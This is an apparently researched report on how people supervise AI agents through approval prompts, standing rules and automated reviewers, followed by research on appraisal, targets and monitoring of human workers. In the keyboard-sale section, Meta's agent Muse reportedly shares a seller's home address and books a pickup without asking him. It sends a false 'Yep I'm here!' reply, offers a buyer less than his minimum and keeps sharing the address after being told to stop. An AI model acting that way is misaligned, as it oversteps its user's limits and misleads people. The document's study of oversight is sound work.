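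Other approvals look more like drift from participants' stated preferences. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant with standing rules answered "never" to an example and later received an approval prompt for the matching overreach action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, or found it harder to refuse a specific, helpful-sounding offer than to reject the idea in general. For example, a manager who would never ask for a maintenance plan might approve one when the purchasing agent proposes it along with a new printer.

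### How far to trust the comparison

Participants in Yan's study could not lose real money or privacy, and they finished in about 11 minutes. They might guard their actual bank records more closely, or approve even more after a month of prompts.

Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it had fewer usable results. These later participants could differ from the others, but the finding holds without them. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action and 19.0 points less than automated review, though only 16 of the 94 had standing rules.

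The evidence for a difference from automated review is weaker. A study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance, so researchers require stronger evidence for each one. In Yan's strictest check, which covered six comparisons, the difference from approval of every action remained significant (*p* = 0.009), but the difference from automated review did not (*p* = 0.068).

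The automated reviewer also performed unrealistically well, sending all seven overreach actions to the participants. The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode missed 17 percent of real overeager actions. If Yan's reviewer had missed the same share and those actions had run, automated review would have blocked about 45 percent of overreach (0.83 × 53.9), not much more than standing rules did. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two quite different settings.

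The three designs differ in several ways at once, including when people decide and how broad each decision is. These four coarse rules worked badly. Narrower rules, such as "allow purchases under $20 that are part of a trip I asked you to book," might do better but would take longer to write.

### Approving a plan and correcting a mistake

People can also supervise an agent by agreeing on a plan before it starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs and web pages as a person would. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved.

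Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help users stop visible problematic actions nearly as much. Chen and colleagues also found that users intervened when they could recognize that a moment called for judgment, and that the right controls alone were not enough.

For the office purchasing agent, this favors a manager who approves the plan "compare the three approved vendors and order the cheapest toner" over one who watches the agent click through three websites. The plan makes the agent less likely to visit a fourth vendor, but if it does, the manager may see the unfamiliar page and not realize that anything is wrong.

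*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes similar habits. The developers set instructions in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. They found planning important because an agent left entirely alone often filled gaps in its instructions wrongly.

### Approval fatigue and misplaced confidence

Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they accumulate, predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that earlier research found that few phone users read or understood the permissions apps requested at installation, and that people tend to accept consent forms that look like familiar boilerplate.

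*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides the best count of supervision problems with agents. It analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36 percent. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, and some reports involved both problems. One agent requested permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can do anything the script contains. Because all 290 reports describe failures, they can't show how much fatigue raises the chance that someone approves a bad request.

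Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support the same explanation. Participants paid less attention over time, almost automatically approved prompts they recognized, and sometimes skipped the review altogether when rushed. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline, so a company should hesitate to treat it as proof that the user trusts the agent.

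Product design often makes users choose between two poor options, frequent permission prompts or an automated reviewer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, found that an automated reviewer is the usual alternative to frequent prompts and that users have little or no control over it.

People also overrate their own checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised agents that wrote code, which sometimes had defects that caused no visible error. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though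 their success at finding defects varied substantially.

Yan's participants also reported feeling in control under all three designs, despite the 20-point gap in protection. So a company will learn little by asking its managers whether they feel able to supervise the purchasing agent. A better test is to add some plainly out-of-scope orders to the approval queue, with safeguards so that none are actually placed, and count how many the managers refuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also recommends measuring how well supervisors detect problems, intervene and recover, and how much time and effort this takes.

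Still, several studies reviewed in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that agents performed better with a person involved than on their own.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

In management, "span of control" is the number of people who report to one supervisor. How many agents one person can supervise depends on how many decisions reach that person and how long each one takes.

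Suppose a company's agents take 400 actions an hour, and a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each. Reviewing an hour's actions takes about 67 minutes, so the reviewer falls about seven minutes further behind every hour. Ten seconds is realistic for a quick decision. Yan's participants with standing rules spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, and at that pace 400 actions would fill almost the whole hour. They also approved two-thirds of the overreach at that speed. If a careful check takes a minute, because the reviewer has to look in the storeroom or find an email, 400 checks take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

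More generally, let *T* be the seconds a reviewer can give to approvals each hour, *a* the actions each agent takes in an hour, *e* the share of them that reach the reviewer, and *t* the seconds each decision takes. The number of agents that one person can supervise is at most:

*T ÷ (a × e × t)*

If each agent takes 40 actions an hour and the reviewer has 30 minutes an hour to spare, the limits are as follows.

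| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Time per decision | Agents one reviewer can supervise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 seconds | 4 |
| 100% | 60 seconds | None |
| 10% | 10 seconds | 45 |
| 10% | 60 seconds | 7 |
| 2% | 60 seconds | 37 |

These averages assume that requests arrive evenly, but in practice they come in bursts. In the simplest model of a queue, when a reviewer is busy half the time, a request waits on average about as long as one decision takes. When the reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is nine times as long. Reviewers therefore need spare time, or they will face a growing line of stalled agents and a strong reason to decide faster.

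The agent doesn't have to stop all work while it waits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software track which steps depend on the action awaiting approval and let the others continue. The purchasing agent could keep comparing paper prices while its toner order is on hold. The paper recommends this because organizations have an incentive to reduce what they oversee if approvals create a bottleneck.

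### What selective escalation saves and risks

The table shows why most operators end up using selective escalation, sending only some actions to a person. Cutting the share of actions sent from 100 to 10 percent lets one reviewer supervise ten times as many agents or spend ten times as long on each decision.

The risk is that some violations never reach the reviewer. Suppose that 10 of the 400 actions in an hour are out of scope. A reviewer who sees everything and refuses 60 percent of the violations, about the rate in Yan's study, stops six. Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer 40 actions, including 8 of the 10 violations. At the same 60 percent, the reviewer stops about five. To stop six, the reviewer has to refuse 75 percent of the violations in the queue. If *s* is the share of violations that the filter catches, *d₁* the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and *d₀* the share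 that the reviewer would refuse when seeing everything, selective escalation stops more violations only if:

*s × d₁ > d₀*

A reviewer with 40 decisions an hour has time to make each one more carefully, so *d₁* could well be higher than *d₀*. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper by Turan, treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that too much escalation can make a system less safe. Yan's results suggest that extra time alone is not enough to improve decisions, at least in a short session. Participants with automated review spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds for those asked to approve every action, but blocked no more of the overreach.

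It therefore matters a good deal which actions are escalated to a person. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding explicitly how to supervise each type of consequential action, including financial transfers, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions. It suggests asking for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* agrees that people often contribute most at decision points and anomalies, but finds that existing examples do not establish the right threshold for escalation, especially for someone who supervises many agents at once.

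Selective escalation also deprives reviewers of context. A manager who sees only orders to new vendors would miss the $900 purchase that the agent split in two. Random audits can partly make up for this and provide an estimate of *s*.

### The keyboard sale

A standing "allow" rule removes the prompt, so supervision depends on whether the user understands what the rule covers. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, misunderstood such a rule.

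Robb was selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and had let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, handle his listings. Muse agreed a deal with a buyer, sent him Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup without telling Robb. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. While he waited, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38, and Robb found out later that night.

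When Robb set up the agent, it asked whether to allow messages to buyers once or always, and he chose always. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, explains that this let Muse keep sending messages from a template that included the pickup address Robb had entered. *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Robb told the Associated Press he had expected the agent to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

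Robb thought he had given permission to send messages. But an agent can disclose an address or agree to a price by sending a message, so one permission covered three different decisions. A friend answering messages for a seller would probably understand that naming a pickup point is part of the job, but would probably still check before promising that the seller would be home at nine.

Meta and its agent described the events differently. NTV's *Satış yapacaktı, yapay zeka pazarlık yapıp alıcıyı evine gönderdi* (2026), a Turkish report, quotes Meta executive David Singleton as finding that Muse had followed direct instructions and requested the necessary permissions. In its message to Robb, Muse said it had misread the permission. The log of what Robb clicked is better evidence than either statement, and Robb says he clicked "always allow".

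Muse also disobeyed Robb's instructions. For another item, it suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged. Robb also says that after he told Muse to stop sharing his address, it sent the address to five friends who were testing it at his request. A clearer permission screen would not have prevented either failure.

Meta had designed Muse with approval fatigue in mind. At its launch, executives told Axios that people asked to approve every small action may start approving by reflex (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse therefore asks for approval of sensitive actions but lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorized them. This is sensible, but the category "messages to buyers" included both low-risk replies and the disclosure of a home address. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human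 Interaction Problem* (2026) argues more generally that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts.

If answering questions, sharing the address and accepting offers had each required a separate permission, Robb could have automated the answers and kept control of the rest. Yan suggests that permission screens show examples of what a rule will cover before the user chooses it. Yan would also let the system turn repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as one for messages to the same recipient, if the user confirms it. Judging by the practitioners' interviews, however, users may have given those approvals carelessly and may confirm the rule carelessly too.

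### Can people check a system that outperforms them?

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, raises a more basic objection to human supervision. Organizations often adopt an automated system because it performs better than people, and then ask people to catch its mistakes. If a company uses an agent because it finds better prices than the purchasing clerk, the clerk is poorly placed to judge when the agent has chosen the wrong vendor, and may make the results worse by overruling it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control rooms in 1983, and added that operators lose the skills they need for supervision once a machine does the daily work.

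The objection is strong when supervision means judging the quality of the work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to find defects in code they had not written, and being active and confident did not make up for the evidence they failed to gather.

Judging whether an action is in scope may take less skill. A manager who could not design a database can still tell that nobody asked the agent to delete one. The clerk may not know whether $310 is a good price for toner, but can easily see that the vendor is new and that the company requires approval for new vendors. Judging scope depends on knowing what the principal wants, and the principal's own staff usually know this better than the agent does, however capable it is.

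This reply works only if the reviewer can see what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action. "Run python3 setup.py" does not show which files the script will change, and working that out takes the expertise that the reply was supposed to make unnecessary. A manager who sees only the second half of the split $900 order also lacks the information needed to judge it.

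*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists four requirements for supervision during a task: a boundary on the agent's authority, a checkpoint suited to the risk, an independent basis for judgment, and the power to stop the action. Approval prompts often don't provide an independent basis for judgment. If the agent writes the explanation, the manager is relying on the agent's own view of whether it should proceed. The gateway could instead write the prompt from its records, stating the amount, the recipient, the limit that applies and any related orders.

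Clear information does not guarantee a good decision. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and named the amount, recipient or data involved. Nobody needed technical skill to see that a lounge pass was not part of the assigned task, yet about a third of the participants who approved every action bought it. They may have decided the pass was worth $25, which a principal is entitled to do. But an employee who approves the purchasing agent's orders is spending the company's money, and may have no authority to approve an extra like this.

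## Does performance appraisal keep workers within the rules?

Performance appraisal is the periodic rating of a worker's results or conduct, which employers use for feedback, pay and promotion. Like AI agents, employees have limited authority. A purchasing clerk, for example, may have a $500 limit on each order and a list of approved vendors, and an employer might hope that a yearly rating gives the clerk a reason to respect both. Psychologists have studied appraisal for a century, but they have mostly studied the accuracy of ratings and the effect of feedback on output. Few studies measured whether workers stayed within their authority.

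### Rating results and rating conduct

Suppose a clerk has a target of cutting supply costs by 10 percent. She cuts them by 12 percent, partly by ordering from a cheap, unapproved vendor. If her manager rates only her results, breaking the rule improves her appraisal. Rating her conduct should lower her score, but only if the manager knows about the vendor.

Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) make a similar distinction in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*. They separate task performance, or doing the job itself, from counterproductivity and organizational deviance, which include breaking the organization's rules. They also point out that workers who score well on one dimension of performance tend to score well on the others. Part of this may be halo, a rater's tendency to let one overall impression affect every score, although they don't think halo explains all of it. A manager who is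 pleased with the 12 percent saving may give the clerk a high mark for following procedure without having looked at any of the orders.

An appraisal can be meant to show workers how to do better or to motivate them with rewards, and these purposes can conflict. For example, a clerk who has misread the vendor list might ask her manager about it in a conversation meant to help her, but keep quiet if the same conversation also determines her bonus.

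### How much of a rating reflects the rater?

In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) used two samples of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager was rated by two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also rated themselves. The ratings were for development, so pay did not depend on them.

When several people rate each manager, a statistical model can separate the sources of variation in the scores. If all seven raters score a manager highly, the model attributes this to the manager's performance. If only one rater gives high scores on every dimension, the model attributes it to that rater. Scullen and colleagues call the variation due to individual raters the idiosyncratic rater effect. It accounted for 62 percent of the variation in one sample and 53 percent in the other. The managers' performance, general and specific together,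 accounted for 21 and 25 percent. The rest came from random error and from differences between the viewpoints of bosses, peers and subordinates.

On these figures, a single rating correlates with the performance it is meant to measure at only about 0.46 to 0.50 (the square roots of 0.21 and 0.25). More raters help. If the other 79 percent of the variation in the first sample were independent from one rater to the next, then averaging *k* ratings would raise the share that reflects performance to:

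*0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.79/k)*

With four raters the share is about 52 percent, and with seven it is about 65 percent.

The model counts as performance only what raters agree on, but raters can disagree because they have seen different things, so it would be a mistake to conclude that more than half of every rating is bias. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, a review of this research, argues that differences between bosses, peers and subordinates may be alternative and perhaps equally valid views of the same person. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* reanalyzed two large samples with a different model and found that the rater's position explained more of the variation, and general performance less, than earlier work had suggested.

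This dispute matters for compliance because raters see different things. A boss sees the clerk's monthly totals, while the colleague at the next desk may see her split a $900 purchase into two orders. Suppose six raters who don't know about the split give her 5 out of 5 for following procedure, and the colleague gives her 1. The average is 4.4, which looks excellent. Averaging works well when raters make independent errors about something they can all observe, but it can hide a violation that only one rater has seen. In that case, the outlying score is the one to investigate.

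*Performance appraisal and performance management* (DeNisi and Murphy, 2017) reviewed a hundred years of research in eight areas: rating scales, criteria for judging ratings, rater training, reactions to appraisal, the purpose of rating, sources of ratings, demographic differences and raters' thought processes. Most of these concern the quality of the rating or how people feel about it, and none is specifically about whether appraised workers obey limits. According to *New approaches to dealing with performance management*, DeNisi and Murphy concluded that researchers had learned something about improving individual performance but still knew very little about how those improvements affect the firm's performance.

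### Feedback can make performance worse

Even an accurate rating is useful as feedback only if the worker does better after hearing it. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from earlier studies, based on 23,663 observations, and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received feedback did better than about 66 percent of those who did not.

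The effects varied widely around the average, and more than a third were negative. Kluger and DeNisi found that neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain this pattern.

They proposed instead that feedback works by directing attention. It can direct attention to the details of the task, to the effort the person is making, or to the person's view of themselves, and it becomes less effective as attention moves toward the self. Consider two things a manager might tell the clerk:

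- "Three of your orders last month had no second quote. The form for requesting one is here."
- "You're the weakest buyer on the team."

The first remark directs her attention to the task and contains the correction. The second gives her cause to worry but doesn't show her what to change. Praise such as "you're a natural at this" can have a similar problem because it is also about the person. Kluger and DeNisi's results fit this account fairly well. Feedback helped less when it included praise or discouragement, or when it was spoken. It helped more when it included the correct solution or showed how much the person had improved since last time.

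This gives an employer some guidance on how to tell a clerk about a breach, but these studies measured task performance, not whether workers followed rules. Feedback may well help a clerk who didn't know that orders over $500 needed approval, because it gives her that information. Its effect on a clerk who knew the rule and broke it to meet a target is less clear.

### When rewarding output crowds out care

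Economists have a well-known explanation of how a reward can make conduct worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Their model has a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

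Suppose the purchasing clerk divides her week between placing orders and checking them, which includes confirming that the vendor is approved and that the price is right. Let *x* be the hours she spends on orders and *y* the hours she spends on checks. The company pays her a bonus of *a* dollars for each hour's worth of orders and *b* dollars for each hour's worth of checks. An hour of either is equally tiring, so the cost to her depends only on the total. She chooses *x* and *y* to maximize:

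*a·x + b·y − C(x + y)*

If *a* is larger than *b*, she earns *a − b* dollars more for each hour she moves from checks to orders and is no more tired, so she will do no checks. She will divide her time between the two only if *a = b*. If the company cannot measure checks, *b* is zero, so it can keep her checking only by setting *a* to zero as well and paying a fixed wage.

Suppose, for example, that she is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, and that a bonus of $20 an hour would get her to work 44. Suppose her week is worth 100 × √(*x·y*) dollars to the company, so orders are worthless if nobody checks them.

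| Pay | Hours on orders | Hours on checks | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, with an instruction to split the time equally | 20 | 20 | $2,000 |
| $20 bonus for orders only | 44 | 0 | $0 |
| $20 bonus for orders and for checks | 22 | 22 | $2,200 |

The bonus for orders alone makes her work harder but destroys the value of her work. The bonus for both tasks is best, but the company can offer it only if it can measure checks. Her four extra hours under that bonus are worth about $40 to her in this example, which leaves a gain of $160. If the measurements are noisy, her pay will depend partly on luck, and she will want compensation for that. If the compensation comes to more than $160, the company would be better off with the fixed wage.

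The result is striking because a fixed wage can be best even when the company measures orders perfectly. But it depends on several assumptions:

- An hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other.
- The company cannot measure one of the tasks.
- The neglected task is essential, so the job is worth nothing without it.
- The worker will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and doesn't mind how she divides it.

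Relaxing the first assumption gives a less extreme answer. Let *B₁* be the value to the company of another hour on orders and *B₂* the value of another hour on checks. Let *k* be the number of hours of checking that each additional hour on orders displaces. If the company measures orders without error and cannot measure checks, and she still does some of both, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to:

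*a = B₁ − k·B₂*

The bonus should equal the value of the additional orders minus the value of the checks they displace. If an hour on orders is worth $50 and an hour of checks is worth $60, the best bonus is $50 when orders displace no checks (*k* = 0) and $20 when each hour on orders displaces half an hour of checks. When each hour on orders displaces nearly a full hour of checks, the formula gives a negative number, and the company should not reward orders at all. If placing orders makes checking easier, perhaps because the clerk gets to know the vendors, *k* is negative and the bonus should be higher than $50.

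The last assumption on the list matters most here. Under a fixed wage, the clerk spends 20 hours on checks because the company told her to and she loses nothing by doing so. The model therefore assumes her obedience and shows how a bonus can undermine it. It doesn't show that fixed pay, or any kind of appraisal, would make an unwilling clerk comply.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat restrictions on what else a worker may do as a substitute for performance incentives, and expect employers to rely on them most where performance is hard to measure. In their account, a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to attend to personal business during working hours than an official on a fixed salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to return to work. The employer can also split tasks between workers. If one clerk places orders and another checks them, the company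 can pay the first a bonus without tempting anyone to skip the checks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is suggestive. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their outlets at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of additional sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. In their view, a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the outlet, so has a reason to look after it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force instead of using independent representatives. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows how often anyone broke a rule, because both concern how firms arrange pay and ownership.

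### Targets and false reports

In the model, the clerk neglects her checks but never lies about them, whereas real workers can also falsify the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether targets encourage unethical behavior. They gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds of a puzzle in which they made words from seven letters. They told one group only to do their best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, which about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

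Participants then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, for each round, whether they had made nine valid words. Those in the third group paid themselves from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills. The experimenters left the room, and participants put their unnamed worksheets and claims in separate sealed boxes. They did not know that a final round had given each of them a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match each worksheet to its claims.

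| | Do your best | Goal of nine words | Goal and $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Participants who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Participants with goals made more false claims, especially when they had narrowly missed their goal. They averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted falling short. Some of these claims must have been honest errors, since anyone who lists nine words without noticing that one is invalid will make a false claim with eight valid words. But carelessness should also produce understatements, and in both groups with goals overstatements clearly outnumbered them. In the do-your-best group, the two were about equally common.

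More than two-thirds of the participants who could earn money never overstated their results. Only one person took money for a round without claiming to have met the goal, and that person took one dollar. Participants seem to have found it easier to misreport a result and accept the resulting payment than to take the money outright.

People often cite the experiment as evidence that a goal can cause dishonesty even without money. This is the weakest of its main results, resting on 10 of 44 people cheating compared with 6 of 57. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that goals could not reduce cheating. A two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.10. The evidence is much stronger for the group with both a goal and money. The difference between the two groups with goals could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish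 whether adding money increases cheating.

The goals didn't clearly raise output either, although Schweitzer and colleagues attribute this partly to the one-minute limit, which left little room for persistence. They also designed the task to be anonymous, and they suggest that goals may not significantly increase misreporting where other people can see a worker's output and hold the worker accountable for it. Their participants were more like a consultant who records her own hours than a purchasing clerk whose every order passes through the company's accounts.

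Later research has focused on why this happens. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* describes a laboratory experiment with several rounds of high, low and changing goals, and attributes some of the misconduct to depletion, the idea that pursuing one high goal after another uses up a person's self-control. This experiment extends the original but doesn't repeat it, and psychologists have since had trouble reproducing the depletion effect in general. *Motivated to disengage* argues that earlier work put too much weight on the rewards for reaching a goal, and looks at how people committed to a goal may excuse what they do to reach it.

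Researchers dispute how far any of this applies at work. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and two colleagues argued that managers overprescribe goals and overlook side effects, including unethical behavior. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed much of the psychological theory of goal setting, replied that the paper relied too heavily on anecdotes. Their objection has some merit. In one of the best-known cases, which Schweitzer and colleagues also cite, the American retailer Sears set difficult goals in the early 1990s for the advisers in its car repair shops. California regulators found that the shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90 percent of the time, and the chairman admitted that the goals had "created an environment where mistakes did occur." The case shows that serious misconduct can accompany hard targets, but without comparable shops that had no such targets,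 nobody can say how much of it the targets caused.

The near-miss result is probably the most useful for a manager. A clerk who has saved 9.8 percent with a week left in the quarter has more reason to use the unapproved vendor than one who has saved 4 percent and given up. If the company has time to check only some of the clerks' orders, it should start with those from clerks who are just short of their targets or have just reached them.

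### Making raters answer for their ratings

Some of the trouble with ratings arises because a manager who gives an honest low score has to face an unhappy employee, while generous scores usually go unchallenged. One remedy is to make raters explain their scores.

Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, tested how accountability affects ratings in an experiment with 247 undergraduates. In two sessions over two weeks, the students played managers, watched a videotaped simulation of their subordinates at work, and rated them. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter rated more accurately than those who did not. But students who were told that their subordinates' earlier ratings had been too low gave higher ratings.

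Accountability seems to make raters more careful, but raters also respond to what they think others want. Suppose the clerk's manager must defend his ratings to a finance director who cares mostly about savings. The manager will probably collect better evidence of how much the clerk saved, but may not spend any more time on how she saved it. If the company wants him to rate compliance accurately, the person who reviews his ratings has to ask about compliance.

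The students also had an easier task than real managers, since they would never have to work with the people on the tape. Employees who rate their own bosses do have to work with them, and they usually give their ratings anonymously. *Accountability and accuracy in subordinates' ratings of their supervisors' performance* (Doyle and Goffin, 2018) calls this arrangement self-accountability. Anonymity protects a clerk who reports that her manager approves orders above his own limit, but it also prevents anyone from asking her which orders she meant.

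### What would measure compliance?

The outcomes in this research are all some distance from the question of whether workers stay within their authority.

| Research | What the researchers measured | Why it isn't compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Scullen and colleagues | Agreement among raters | Raters can agree about a clerk and all miss the same breach |
| Kluger and DeNisi | Performance on a task | A clerk can perform better by breaking a rule |
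| Holmstrom and Milgrom | Nothing directly; they derive how a worker would divide effort | The worker is assumed to follow instructions that cost her nothing |
| Schweitzer and colleagues | False reports of results | Honest reports can describe unauthorized acts |
| Mero and Motowidlo | Accuracy of ratings | An accurate rating may not change what the worker does next |

False reporting comes closest to exceeding authority, because it at least breaks a rule. But a clerk who orders from an unapproved vendor and records the purchase correctly has exceeded her authority without misreporting anything.

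In principle, a company could test this directly by randomly assigning some of its clerks to an appraisal that scores them on staying within purchasing limits, leaving the others on the old form, and comparing how often each group exceeds its limits. Auditors would need to examine a random sample of orders without knowing which form each clerk was on. The company should not rely on violations that managers or clerks report, because a clerk whose bonus depends on a clean record has a reason to hide her breaches, and reports could fall even if breaches did not.

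The sample would have to be large. Suppose that 1 percent of orders exceed the clerk's authority and that the new appraisal cuts this to 0.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the auditors would need about 4,700 orders from each group if every order were independent. But some clerks break rules habitually and others almost never do, so orders from the same clerk are correlated. If that correlation were just 0.05 and the auditors examined 100 orders from each clerk, they would need about 28,000 orders from 280 clerks in each group, and few employers have that many purchasing clerks. A smaller study would be enough if violations were more common, if the appraisal had a larger effect, or if the study looked only at situations where clerks are tempted, such as the last week before a target falls due.

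## Do supervision and sanctions make workers comply?

Studies of supervision provide more direct evidence about compliance than studies of ratings, because they often measure violations such as stolen cash, invented records and missed days of work. In most of the field studies, checking what workers did and penalizing violations made violations less common. But in some experiments, control made people less cooperative, and in one it made them more likely to cheat.

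### When a violation does not pay

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offense against the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. If *G* is the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the probability of detection, then in the simplest version a violation does not pay when:

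*p × F > G*

Suppose an unapproved vendor offers the purchasing clerk a $100 gift card for an order, and the company would fine her $1,000 if it found out. She loses money on average by placing the order if the chance of detection is above 10 percent. If the company would also take back the gift card, the threshold falls to 9.1 percent (100 ÷ 1,100).

The chance of detection is lower than the share of orders the company checks, because auditors miss some violations. If they recognize 80 percent of the violations in the orders they examine, the company has to check 12.5 percent of orders to reach a 10 percent chance of detection. Secret audits can find violations, but they don't deter workers who don't know about them.

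Since only the product of *p* and *F* matters in this formula, a company could raise the fine to $10,000 and let the chance of detection fall to 1 percent. Checking orders costs money and announcing a larger fine costs almost nothing, so the theory seems to favor rare checks and heavy penalties. This is harder in practice, because the worst most employers can do to a clerk is dismiss her. If her job is worth $5,000 more to her than the next best one, dismissal deters a $100 violation when the chance of detection is above 2 percent. If she has already decided to leave, she loses nothing by being dismissed, so no amount of checking will deter her.

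The evidence from crime also counts against relying on heavy penalties. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin's fullest review of this research, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more consistently than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds little deterrence. One plausible reason is that offenders gain immediately, while the last years of a long sentence are far away and may never come.

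Nagin's reviews concern crime in general, and a clerk, unlike a burglar, has a salary and a reputation to lose. Still, the reviews suggest that a company worried about unapproved vendors should check more orders before it threatens larger penalties.

### Do workers respond to more checks?

Nagin also co-wrote *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002), which reports one of the few experiments that varied the amount of checking in a real workplace. It studied call centers whose employees asked people for donations. Employees earned more if they recorded more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company called back some of the supposed donors to check, and the researchers varied the rate of monitoring that employees experienced.

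Economists' usual model, which Nagin and colleagues call the "rational cheater" model, predicts that employees will cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction of the employees they studied behaved this way, inventing more pledges when monitoring was lighter, but many others did not respond to the monitoring rate at all. Whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them in general.

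How much an employer should spend on checks depends on this mixture. Suppose 30 of 100 clerks would accept the gift card whenever they expected to gain from it, and the other 70 would refuse it regardless. More checking can deter only the 30. The company usually can't tell who they are, so it has to check everyone, and most of the orders it checks will come from clerks who would have refused anyway.

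*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) is a larger study with figures for actual theft. It covers about two years of records from 392 restaurants in five American chains. The restaurants had adopted software called Restaurant Guard, which searches sales records for signs that a server is stealing, for example by taking cash for a drink and then canceling the sale. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the servers involved, and flagged only cases too obvious for a server to defend.

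The order in which restaurants got the software depended mainly on where the vendor's installation team was working that week. Although this order was not random, it probably had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare changes at restaurants that had just adopted the software with changes at restaurants that did not have it yet.

| Weekly outcome per restaurant | Change after adoption |
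|---|---|
| Identifiable theft | Down $24 (22%) |
| Total revenue | Up $2,975 (about 7%) |
| Drink sales | Up $927 (about 10.5%) |

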